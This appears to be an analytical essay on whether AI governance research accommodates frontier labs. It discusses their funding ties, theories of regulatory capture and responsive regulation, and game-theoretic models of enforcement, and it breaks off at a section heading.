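# Does AI governance research accommodate frontier labs instead of constraining them?

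## What the charge says and what would have to be true

AI governance researchers study which rules, institutions and company practices should steer AI development. Much of their work concerns frontier labs, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Critics charge that the field accommodates these companies instead of constraining them. They say that researchers have close ties to the labs and recommend measures the labs can accept, which makes continued scaling (training ever larger and more capable models) look responsibly managed. Defenders reply that legislatures adopt only what the companies can tolerate, and that cooperation now can lead to rules with real sanctions later.

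In this dispute, accommodation means shaping a proposal to fit what developers already do or will accept. A constraint is a rule that changes what a developer does, against its wishes if necessary, and that someone else can enforce. Critics also use the term legitimation, which means making an activity look acceptable or well governed so that pressure to stop or restrict it falls.

Many people on both sides think advanced AI could be very dangerous. In a post reproduced in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, the physicist Max Tegmark divides AI safety advocates into two camps. One wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because it expects someone to build AI far beyond human ability anyway. The other opposes racing at all. Tegmark belongs to the second camp, and his labels reflect that. A researcher who opposes the race may still draft a modest rule because it can pass,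 so the labels fit the present dispute only loosely.

### The researchers, their funders and their audience

Think tanks, universities, nonprofits and the labs do governance research. One of the larger specialist groups is the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025 and spent $11.9 million that year, nearly twice as much as in 2024. The money came from philanthropic funders, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. One grant, listed in Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025), was for $2.8 million.

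The wider field depends heavily on one of these donors, Coefficient Giving. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, puts its spending on AI safety at about $400 million in 2025, against $60 million for Longview, the next largest. Many of the figures are estimates, and they cover technical research as well as governance. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, gave the field nothing in 2025, but the bulletin projects that it will give about $250 million in 2026. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI already help fund some research on testing AI models through the AI Safety Fund, which makes grants to independent researchers.

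GovAI advises the companies, helps to write rules for them, and trains staff for both the companies and the governments that oversee them. In 2025 its staff commented on the companies' own safety policies, and one of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models. Others went on secondment to the British technology ministry and the OECD, the intergovernmental economic body. Former fellows took jobs at the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

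### What the critics object to

A voluntary framework is a safety commitment that a company writes or signs and can change without legal penalty. The best-known kind is the responsible scaling policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) dates the first one to September 2023, when Anthropic published a policy it had developed with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. By December 2025 twelve companies had published something similar. Under these policies, if tests show that a model has reached a certain capability, the company must put certain safeguards in place. The obvious weakness is that the company writes the promise, judges whether the condition holds, and can revise both. The same paper cites the governance researcher Jonas Schuett, who argued that pausing development costs so much that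 companies have a strong incentive to comply only on the surface, and proposed internal audits as a remedy.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, which helps people judge whether it is dangerous. An evaluation regime also includes the testers, the terms of their access and the decisions that depend on the results. The frameworks cannot work without evaluations, because someone has to test whether the "if" condition has been met. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that it suits companies to present evaluations as rigorous enough to trigger safeguards but also as too young a science to legislate on. Their example is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 about a California bill that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The two positions are compatible, however, because a test can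 be good enough for a company's own warning system and still change too fast to be written into law.

Incremental regulation adds limited duties, such as publishing a safety policy or reporting incidents, and postpones or omits licences and bans. Such laws often cover only the largest companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, published a proposal for a statute that would regulate large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Critics worry that such a law starts from whatever the companies chose to write in their own policies. Defenders see this as an advantage, because the law turns promises that companies could withdraw into legal duties.

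### One proposal, two laws

A hypothetical bill has one operative sentence: "A frontier developer must report every serious safety incident to the Office of AI Incidents within ten days." In this example, the large labs already keep internal incident logs, and their lobbyists do not object.

One version of the law accommodates companies by letting each developer decide which incidents are serious. The office can only file the reports, and a company that stays silent faces no penalty. The other version has the same operative sentence, but the office defines "serious", can demand the logs and question engineers, fines the company for each day of silence, and can ask a court to halt a product until the report arrives. This version is a constraint because a company that would prefer to hide an embarrassing failure has to disclose it. Neither the operative sentence nor the careers of the people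 who drafted it would show which version a law was.

The example needs two qualifications. An office's legal powers do little if it has three employees and no engineers. An enforceable duty that restates current practice can still matter, because it holds a company to that practice when competition gives the company a reason to drop it. Whether the labs "would do it anyway" therefore has to be asked for as long as the rule is in force, since the answer may change after it passes.

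Enforcement seems to be rare. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* scores 21 governance instruments against eight areas of risk and finds provisions backed by enforcement in only 2% of the combinations, or three or four out of 168. One person did the scoring, and it measures breadth, so a narrow law with severe penalties would score zero in most areas. The scores are also weak evidence of whether any rule changed a company's conduct.

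### Four claims inside one charge

The charge combines four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Content | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | The researchers are close to the labs | Funding, careers, board seats, terms of access |
| Low demands | Their proposals ask for little that the labs would not do anyway | Company conduct before and after a measure, above all when compliance is costly |
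| Relief of pressure | The proposals lower the pressure for stronger rules | Lawmakers, journalists or voters who drop a stronger demand because a weaker measure exists |
| Displacement | Without the proposals, stronger rules would have been more likely | Comparable bills or countries where the weaker option was missing; a believable route to passing the stronger one |

Closeness is the easiest to document. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that has urged labs to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. It reports recurring names on boards and shared funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. The chief executive of one organisation had earlier advised OpenAI and run the AI programme at Longview. GovAI has had similar ties. According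 to an older GovAI page, *Conflict of Interest*, its founder chaired its advisory board while working at DeepMind, although GovAI took no donations from for-profit organisations and asked people with conflicts to step back from decisions.

Such ties could weaken a proposal. In *What just happened?*, a former OpenAI researcher recalls voting down a critical forum post, probably out of fear that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. That episode concerns technical research, but a policy researcher with the same fear might leave a demand out of a paper without readers knowing.

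Still, close ties to a lab do not show that a group demands little of it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes a ratings group, SaferAI, that downgraded Anthropic despite having funding ties to the company. The essay objects to the arrangement regardless of the ratings, which is a fair point about conflicts of interest but a separate issue from accommodation. GovAI has criticised approaches that let companies lower their safeguards when a competitor releases a model. Even employees of frontier companies have called for governance that paces frontier development, according to *The key bottleneck for effective AI governance*. Critics on the political right draw the opposite conclusion from the same ties. Crozier (2026) argues in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that backing from Anthropic's allies discredits groups that warn about AI, not groups that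 are too easy on the company.

Even if a proposal does ask for little, it may not reduce the pressure for stronger rules, because hardly anyone outside the field notices it. It may even increase that pressure. Critics can quote a published commitment when the company breaks it, and a weak reporting duty can produce the facts that justify a strong one. Yew and Judge argue that evaluations and if-then commitments relieve the pressure by steering regulators towards voluntary standards and legitimizing self-governance. Their evidence is largely what companies told governments and which research the companies paid for. It shows more clearly that companies tried to influence regulators than that any regulator changed course. Yew and Judge also say explicitly that the tools may work as protection.

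Displacement is harder still to show, because it concerns something that did not happen. If the stronger rule never had a chance, pressure for it can fall without affecting the law. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* offers two other reasons why no major jurisdiction had banned the most dangerous research: the threat did not seem immediate, or governments feared that a ban would push the work elsewhere. Money matters too. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, describe a political fund that started with more than $100 million from technology investors and an OpenAI founder to discourage AI regulation in the United States. By October 2026 it was reporting no new donations for the previous quarter, while funds that favour AI safety had become a major force, and neither development depended much on what a think tank recommended.

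The critics have some evidence that bolder demands can win support. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 supported its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risk and superintelligence. Others had advised the group to stick to current issues. The result counts against the assumption that politicians will not listen to talk of extinction. But backing a campaign is far easier for a lawmaker than voting for a statute that the industry opposes, and the figure does not show that moderate proposals were the obstacle to binding regulation.

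### Two forms of the defence

Defenders can concede that governance researchers are close to the labs, and even that they demand little of them, and still think the work worthwhile. Their feasibility argument is that a weaker measure that is adopted does more good than a stronger one that is not. Whether this justifies campaigning for the weaker measure depends on how much the campaign reduces the stronger one's chance of passing. Suppose, for illustration, that a strong rule is worth 10 units of safety and has a 20% chance of passing, for an expected value of 2, while a modest rule is worth 3 units and has a 60% chance, for an expected value of 1.8. If campaigning for the modest rule cuts the strong rule's chance to 10%, and the benefits simply add up, the total is 2.8 and the campaign was the better choice. If it eliminates the strong rule's chance, the total is 1.8 and the campaign did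 harm. The campaign breaks even if the strong rule is left with a 2% chance.

The feasibility argument therefore holds only if displacement is small or the strong rule's chance of passing was tiny from the start. A bill's chance of passing also depends in part on whether experts call it reasonable, so experts who dismiss a rule as unrealistic help make it less likely to pass.

The other form of the defence is that cooperation with the labs builds the knowledge and institutions that binding rules will later need. A regulator cannot enforce a danger threshold that nobody knows how to measure. Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, writes that decision-makers often lack essential information even about what current AI systems can do, and that expertise and staff are scarce, especially in government. GovAI expects much of its work on company frameworks in 2026 to concern compliance with new legal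 requirements in California, New York and the EU. Research on voluntary promises has thus become useful in law, as defenders said it would. A critic can accept this and still object that lawmakers modelled the laws on the promises.

The test between the two readings is whether the new capacity lasts when a company stops cooperating. If evaluators immediately lose their access and the regulator loses its data, cooperation has produced little that a binding rule could rely on.

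### Two charges that sound similar

Some critics say that research delays action. Yew and Judge cite Stephen Casper and colleagues, who compare calls for "evidence-based" AI policy to the tactics of denial and delay used in the debates over tobacco and climate change. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* argues similarly that what matters is whether roughly 100 to 1,000 influential people come to believe in the danger, and that further papers will not settle this. These critics object to waiting, or to spending effort on study when persuasion is missing. The charge of accommodation is about what the proposals ask for. A think tank could accommodate labs without any delay by publishing a weak bill tomorrow. If it instead wanted five years of study before a strict licensing law, it would delay action but not accommodate them.

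Other critics say that safety rules protect established companies from competitors, because OpenAI can afford a compliance department and a start-up cannot. They think the rules demand too much, whereas critics who make the accommodation charge think they demand too little. A costly licence could shut out small rivals and still force the largest labs to do things they would rather not do. People often treat the two complaints as one, and the phrase "self-serving regulation" in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on Anthropic from November 2026, could mean either. Both are versions of an older worry about regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

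## How regulators and researchers come to serve an industry, 1971 to 2022

Complaints about regulatory capture are more than a century old. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. He reasoned that the Commission "satisfies the popular clamor" for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would adopt the railroads' view as it aged. His argument is close to the modern legitimation claim. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that scholars have repeatedly cited the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the Commission, although it proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected them to.

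### Stigler's market for regulation

In a 1971 article, the economist George Stigler turned the complaint that regulators serve industry into a theory. He and Claire Friedland had earlier studied electric utilities and found no evidence that regulation lowered prices for consumers (ProMarket, 2022), and the theory offered an explanation.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, set out the argument that companies can gain from the state's unique power to compel people to pay taxes and obey rules. Government can pay companies subsidies, keep competitors out, restrict substitutes for their products or hold prices up. Companies usually prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. Politicians control these favours, and they need votes, campaign money and jobs for party workers, all of which companies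 can help to supply.

The public rarely outbids the companies, even when it has more to lose in total. Suppose a rule costs each of 12 million customers one dollar a year and gives five firms an extra $2 million each. The customers lose $12 million and the firms gain $10 million. But no customer will spend an afternoon studying the rule to save a dollar, while each firm can sensibly spend almost $2 million a year to keep it. Five firms can also organise far more easily than 12 million customers. Stigler concluded that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which operates mainly for the industry's benefit.

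Stigler's evidence was thin. He compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, and found stricter limits where railroad hauls were short, which is where trucks competed most with trains. Carpenter later suggested that long hauls may instead be typical of sparsely populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. Events also went against the strong form of the theory. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States deregulated airlines and trucking, removing the kind of barrier that Stigler expected firms to secure, and new environmental rules took effect over industry's objections. Sam Peltzman, another economist, had by then revised the theory so that regulators also weigh support from consumers, and no industry gets everything it wants.

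Stigler expected capture to produce regulation that shuts out rivals. The complaint that AI safety rules protect OpenAI from start-ups comes from his theory. The charge that AI governance research accommodates frontier labs is closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies get government to weaken rules or leave them unenforced. They describe preemption, in which federal authorities override state law, as one form of corrosive capture. Federal banking agencies used it against state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s.

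### What counts as proof of capture

Stigler thought that researchers should infer the purpose of a law from its effects, by looking at who gained. But almost every rule makes somebody richer, so a search for winners nearly always succeeds. Carpenter and Moss ask for more. In their view, anyone who alleges capture should:

- state what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence or argument could overturn;
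- show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Most accusations of regulatory capture fail because they show only that someone had a motive or benefited. Carpenter and Moss compare them to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard a man quarrel with his father days before the father was murdered. The quarrel makes the son a suspect but is not enough to convict him. A regulator who later takes a job with a company he oversaw raises the same kind of suspicion. Evidence that an industry benefits from a rule does not prove capture either. When large firms stopped asking for changes to American limits on cotton dust in workplaces, the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors.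 But the rule could also have survived because of inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing American law.

People who accuse a regulator of serving an industry also tend not to define the public interest, and without a definition they can't show that policy moved away from it. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call the weakness of the evidence an open secret in the field. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline business, is probably the closest to a proven case, but even there they find no firm proof that the airlines caused the policy.

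The test is strict, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss real cases. Companies hold most of the records of their own intentions, so an outsider's failure to prove capture does not show that it didn't happen.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than it would be without the regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap or replace the regulation. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. A defender of modest AI rules could concede that the rules are weakly captured and still prefer them to no rules, a position close to the feasibility argument.

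### Information capture

Officials can end up serving an industry without taking a bribe or hoping for a job in it. Wagner (2010) explains how information alone can cause this in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*. American agencies must consider everything that anyone submits about a proposed rule, and the law doesn't limit the volume, whereas appeals courts cap the length of lawyers' briefs.

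Companies know their own technology, can pay engineers and lawyers, and risk little by sending regulators another thousand pages. Each addition makes the process more expensive to follow, until public interest groups with small budgets drop out. Officials then work from a record that comes mostly from the companies, which also threaten to sue, so even officials determined to resist may give way on many points. Companies can do this deliberately, but Wagner argues that it also happens unintentionally. Carpenter and Moss would not call the unintentional kind capture, although its effect on the rule could be the same.

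In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) looked for such an imbalance in 90 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution from industry. The EPA has a reputation for resisting ordinary capture. Law students went through the agency's records, counted its contacts with outsiders and classified the changes it made after public comment.

| Average for each rule | Industry | Public interest groups |
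|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the EPA published a proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |

Industry commented on every rule, and public interest groups on fewer than half. After the comments came in, the EPA made about 13 significant changes to each rule, and 83% of those changes weakened the rule. The EPA also made more weakening changes to rules that drew more industry comments.

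The EPA had practical reasons to listen to industry. One EPA official told the researcher Cary Coglianese that officials would write ridiculous rules if they worked from textbooks without industry's help. A corporate official described spending about nine months on a 300-page document that included a draft regulation. The company submitted it before the EPA had really started its own work.

These figures are better evidence of unequal access than of harm. The EPA generally did not record who had asked for each change, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that industry wanted the weakening ones. The students sometimes disagreed about how to classify a change, and they could not reliably separate large changes from trivial ones. Some weakening changes may also have corrected real mistakes and so served the public better. One proposed remedy for unequal access is tripartism, which would give public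 interest groups a seat alongside the regulator and the firm, with the same information and power to act.

### Cultural capture

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asks why American bank regulators adopted so many of the banks' positions before the crash of 2008. Kwak, a law professor, thinks bribery and career hopes only partly explain this, and that regulators are also more likely to accept a view from people they identify with, look up to or see often.

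Each of these influences has some experimental support. People sorted into arbitrary groups tend to trust their own group more. In one experiment, players offered more money to people they believed had done well in a quiz, though the experimenters had in effect picked these "stars" at random. In a study of relationships at work, supermarket cashiers adjusted their pace to that of colleagues who sat behind them and could watch them, but only if they often shared shifts.

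Banks had the advantage over consumer groups on all three counts. People moved back and forth between the agencies and the banks, so regulators could easily see lobbyists as members of their own group. Finance was rich and glamorous, and winners of the Nobel Prize in economics favoured efficient markets and financial innovation. Regulators who could not follow the mathematics had to choose between an old method that everyone knew was crude and a new one that famous economists supported. Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most on complex questions where the evidence is unsettled, because people then rely on those they trust.

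The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks, is an unusually well-documented case. In 2009 its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why it had failed to see the financial crisis coming. ProPublica reports that Beim, after dozens of interviews, found that examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, that managers weakened findings to reach a consensus, and that a number of employees thought supervisors deferred too much to the banks. One supervisor told Beim that he had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job. Senior officers asked Beim to delete the remark, and he refused.

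The New York Fed later stationed specialist examiners inside the largest banks. One of them, Carmen Segarra, was assigned to Goldman Sachs and recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. In one, the Fed's team discussed a transaction that its leader considered "legal but shady". An examiner worried that hard questions would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future, although the law required banks to provide information on request. The New York Fed fired Segarra after seven months. It says it fired her for her performance, and it rejects the allegations about its supervision. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on the merits.

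The recordings are good evidence of deference, but other causes may have contributed to it. The team's leader said that the New York Fed's general counsel had warned him not to assert powers the institution lacked, so some of the restraint may have been legal caution. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that every regulatory decision has many causes and that data on regulators' social ties are hard to find, but still thinks it would be a mistake to guard only against bribery. Carpenter and Moss apply their usual test here too, which requires that companies set out to shape opinion for their own gain and that the public lost as a result.

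### Industry money and academic research

Officials rely on academic authority when they cannot judge a question themselves, so companies have a reason to care what researchers think, even though researchers do not write binding rules. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the AI case in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) by comparing large technology companies with tobacco companies. They argue that both industries funded academics for the same purposes: to look socially responsible, to influence universities, to steer the questions scientists ask, and to find sympathetic academics to promote.

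The Abdallas searched CVs, personal websites and other public sources to find which computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received corporate grants, awards or jobs. They also traced the funding of academics who wrote about AI ethics. In each group, more than half of the people whose funding they could establish had received money from large technology companies.

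That share depends on how the Abdallas counted. It excludes academics who disclose nothing, and they may differ from those who publish full CVs. A small award from years ago can count as much as a large current grant. The four departments are among the most prestigious in North America, so they may not represent the field. The Abdallas did not test whether funded researchers reached different conclusions from unfunded ones, so by Carpenter and Moss's standard they documented only a motive and an opportunity.

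The study appeared during a wider dispute about "ethics washing", the accusation that companies use ethical principles, boards and institutes to ward off regulation. Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military project. In 2019 it announced an outside ethics council, then dissolved it less than two weeks later after a protest over one of its members. The same year, Facebook pledged $7.5 million to the Technical University of Munich for an institute on AI ethics.

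Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's expert group on AI, made a more specific complaint in 2019. He wrote that the group, in which industry was heavily represented, had dropped the "red lines" he had helped draft on uses such as autonomous weapons. This is closer to evidence of capture than a funding total, because he identified a text that was weakened and the people who wanted it weakened, though his account is that of a member who lost the argument.

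In another conflict, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru says Google fired her. Google said that it had accepted her resignation and that the paper did not meet its standards.

Defenders of industry-funded work replied that a grant alone does not show that a conclusion is biased. A company may fund people who already agree with it, or people who go on to criticise it, as Gebru did while employed at Google. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned in 2020 against "ethics bashing", by which she meant dismissing moral philosophy because companies misuse it.

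Funding may leave individual researchers' views unchanged and still shape a whole field, because funders can decide which questions get staff and money. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared the conclusions of review articles on passive smoking and found that authors with ties to the tobacco industry were far more likely to conclude that it was harmless. From 2024, researchers turned to studying industry influence on AI policy work.

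### Evidence that would count in the AI case

Governance researchers are not regulators, so a full case for capture through research must show both that a lab influenced the researchers and that the researchers influenced the rule. Close ties alone are not enough to show either.

Better evidence would start with a statement of what protection the public needs, preferably written before any lab had commented. Successive drafts of a proposal could then show whether it moved towards what the labs wanted. Emails, written comments or grant terms could show whether a lab asked for the change, and the researchers' explanations could show whether they had a sound technical reason to accept it. Wagner and colleagues could count contacts because the EPA had logged them. Think tanks and labs have no general duty to publish such a log, so a lack of records proves little either way.

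Where documents are missing, comparing researchers can help. If those with lab ties recommend weaker measures than equally expert researchers without them, the ties may be the cause, but labs may also have chosen people who already held those views. It is stronger evidence of influence if a researcher starts recommending weaker measures after receiving a grant or spending time at a lab.

Information capture calls for different checks. Labs control most of the facts about their unreleased models, so a proposal may rest on data that only they could supply. A lab could distort such a proposal even while answering every question honestly. One would want to check whether anyone else could test the data, and whether groups with small budgets could afford to take part.

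## Responsive regulation: the case for cooperating first, from 1992

A regulator that depends on companies for information has a reason to stay on good terms with them. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite built a theory of enforcement around this and other advantages of cooperation. Ayres is a lawyer and economist, and Braithwaite is an Australian criminologist who had interviewed executives and watched inspectors in industries such as coal mining and nursing homes.

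In 1992, most scholars of regulation thought that companies obey the law only under threat of punishment, while most regulators thought that persuasion worked. Ayres and Braithwaite thought each view was right some of the time. Under responsive regulation, a regulator starts with persuasion, escalates to sanctions when a firm does not cooperate, and returns to persuasion when the firm reforms. Defenders of collaborative AI governance can use the theory to explain why starting with cooperation need not mean giving in to the labs. But the theory supports starting this way only where the regulator can escalate.

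### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite draw a regulator's options as a pyramid, wide at the base because most enforcement should happen there. In their example, an inspector first tries to persuade the firm. If that fails, the agency escalates to a warning letter, then a civil fine, then criminal prosecution. After that it temporarily shuts the plant or suspends the firm's licence, and finally it revokes the licence permanently. They thought this version might suit workplace safety or nursing homes, and that other industries would need different sanctions.

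The middle rungs matter because a regulator whose only real power is to close a company will rarely dare to use it. If a broadcasting regulator can only take a television station off the air, the station knows the public would not accept that penalty for an ordinary offence. A regulator with several sanctions can respond to each offence proportionately. Escalation also discourages firms from delaying compliance in the hope of negotiating a more lenient deal, because the penalties increase as they stall.

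Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that a severe sanction at the top lets the regulator be gentler at the base. A firm that could eventually lose its licence has good reason to settle while the inspector is still only talking, so the regulator rarely needs the sanction. They call such an agency a "benign big gun". Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had earlier studied 96 Australian regulatory agencies and found a group that fitted this description, including the central bank. These agencies had enormous powers and almost never used them, but the data could not show whether they achieved more than other agencies did.

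Some of a regulator's threat can be bluff. Keith Hawkins found that British water pollution inspectors, who could expect the courts to impose only trivial fines, worked hard to make prosecution look inevitable and humiliating. A company with good lawyers and a reason to fight could have exposed the bluff.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose a second pyramid for whole industries. It starts with self-regulation and ends with detailed government rules and automatic punishment. One of the levels between is enforced self-regulation, in which the government requires each firm to write its own rules, approves them, and enforces them when the firm fails to. A lab that publishes a scaling policy has written its own rules, but the policy remains at the base of the pyramid unless the government approves and enforces it. Ayres and Braithwaite expect self-regulation to work best when the industry can see that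 the government is ready to move to a stricter level.

### Why punishing first can backfire

*Responsive Regulation* argues that punishment costs more than persuasion. A mining inspectorate that prosecutes every breach spends more time in court than in mines. Firms that expect punishment also look for loopholes, the government writes narrower rules to close them, and inspectors check for simple, visible breaches while missing larger dangers. Companies share methods of legal resistance through their trade networks. Persuasion also has an advantage where technology changes faster than anyone can rewrite the rules, a point AI researchers later made about their own field.

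Braithwaite's fieldwork suggested that punishment can also weaken people's existing motives to do right. He met nursing home managers who did expensive things for residents even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. These managers resented inspectors who assumed the worst of them. Ayres and Braithwaite think that most people in business care about both money and doing right, and that the regulator's approach affects which motive prevails.

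Friendly inspectors also learn more from a company's employees. Braithwaite often saw a mine's safety director or a nursing home's head nurse take an inspector aside, describe a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix, and point to the files that proved it. At an AI lab, the equivalent might be a safety researcher who tells an outside evaluator about a worrying test result. But employees inform partly because the regulator can punish someone, so an agency that never punishes would lose this advantage too.

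Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey if the threat to punish the 5% was credible. These figures are one official's impression, but if they are roughly right, a regulator needs to punish a few firms so that it can trust the rest to obey.

### The game between regulator and firm

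Scholz (1984) had already supplied the mathematics for cooperating first in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*. He modelled enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate.

Scholz's example came from two pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm and the agency agreed on changes to production that cut emissions by more than the legally required equipment would have, and at lower cost. In the other, a firm fought the agency for years, then installed the smallest device the law allowed and ran it inefficiently. For illustration, Scholz assumed that the first outcome removed 100 tons of pollution a year for $2 million and the second removed 75 tons for $3 million. Both sides in the cooperative case still had a reason to cheat.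 The firm could have misled the agency and spent only $1 million, and the agency could have accepted the changes and then demanded the equipment as well.

Simpler numbers show how cooperation can survive these temptations. Let the firm's payoff in each round be as follows.

| | Regulator trusts | Regulator is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3 | 0 |
| Firm evades | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, the firm should evade, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. In a repeated game, whether it should evade depends on its discount factor, *d*, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Scholz calculates *d* by multiplying the ordinary discount on future money by the firm's estimate of the chance of another round.

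Suppose the regulator trusts the firm until the firm evades once, and is then hostile forever. A firm that always complies gets 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*). A firm that evades gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Complying is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or *d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Scholz points out that under permanent hostility, a blacklisted firm has no reason to improve. Like Ayres and Braithwaite, he favours tit for tat, in which the regulator trusts first and then copies the firm's previous move. But forgiveness weakens the deterrent, because a firm can evade once, comply through one round of hostility, and then recover the regulator's trust. It gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so it will comply only if *d* is at least 2/3.

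An ordinary company should pass either test. Scholz took a 20% annual cost of capital as typical of industrial corporations, which makes *d* about 0.83 if another yearly round is certain.

A firm that expects one decisive gain may not pass this test. Suppose a developer sees only a 50% chance that the regulator will still have any power over it next year, because by then it expects to have built a system that makes it too important to punish. Its *d* falls to about 0.42, and it evades, even if it is no greedier or more hostile to regulation than before.

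Whether the firm evades also depends on the size of the prize. When *d* is 5/6, a lifetime of compliance is worth 18. Evading for a prize of 13 and then facing permanent hostility is also worth 18, so the firm will evade for any prize above 13. If the regulator could instead revoke the firm's licence and leave it with nothing in later rounds, the firm would evade only for a prize above 18. Revocation cannot deter evasion for a larger prize because it already takes everything the firm would gain in later rounds, so the regulator would have to confiscate the prize or prevent the act.

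Slow detection weakens cooperation in a similar way. Scholz models it as a longer round, since the firm enjoys its gains until the regulator notices. If discovery takes three years, a yearly *d* of 0.83 becomes 0.58 for the whole round. If it takes four, *d* falls to 0.48, which is too low for cooperation even under the threat of permanent hostility.

### Tripartism, and capture that helps

Repeated dealings also give companies time to win over their regulators. In the Australian study, agencies tended to cooperate with firms and avoid prosecutions when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that this pattern could be evidence of healthy cooperation or regulatory capture. Frontier AI has several of the same features: a handful of developers, and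 specialists who move between labs, think tanks and government institutes. The theory therefore gives defenders a reason to see some value in close ties, but no way to tell from the ties alone whether they reflect healthy cooperation or capture.

Their remedy is tripartism, in which a public interest group sees all the information that the regulator sees, has a seat when the regulator and the firm negotiate, and can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. In a unionised factory, for example, an elected safety representative would accompany the inspector, receive the inspection report, and could take the company to court if the inspector wrongly let it off. A firm would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. Other groups should be able to compete for the seat, so that members and rivals can replace a group that grows too friendly. Ayres and Braithwaite warn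 that legal rights are of little use to a group without money or expertise, and suggest that the state pay for technical advice.

They also deny that capture is always harmful. In their model, capture means that the regulator comes to care about the firm's interests. A regulator that cares a little about costs will not demand expensive equipment from a firm that has already cut its emissions by other means. They call capture efficient when it replaces mutual hostility with cooperation and both sides gain. Capture does harm when the regulator keeps trusting a firm that evades the rules. An AI evaluator who drops a pointless test after a lab objects may show beneficial capture, while one who stays quiet about a failed test would show the harmful kind.

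Under the payoffs used above, a regulator that gives more weight to the firm's interests starts tolerating evasion before it stops wanting to exploit compliant firms. The regulator gets 5 for exploiting a compliant firm, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual hostility and 0 for trusting an evader, and *a* is the weight it puts on the firm's payoff instead of its own. Trusting an evader is then worth 5*a* to the regulator, which beats hostility once *a* passes 0.2. Exploiting a compliant firm is worth 5(1 − *a*), which falls below the value of cooperation only once *a* passes 0.4. A regulator with a weight of 0.3 would therefore tolerate evasion and still be tempted to exploit firms that comply. Other payoffs can reverse the order. Ayres and Braithwaite hope that a professional culture can separate the two effects, if officials learn to think it unreasonable to exploit a cooperative firm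 and corrupt to ignore an evasive one.

### What tests of the theory found

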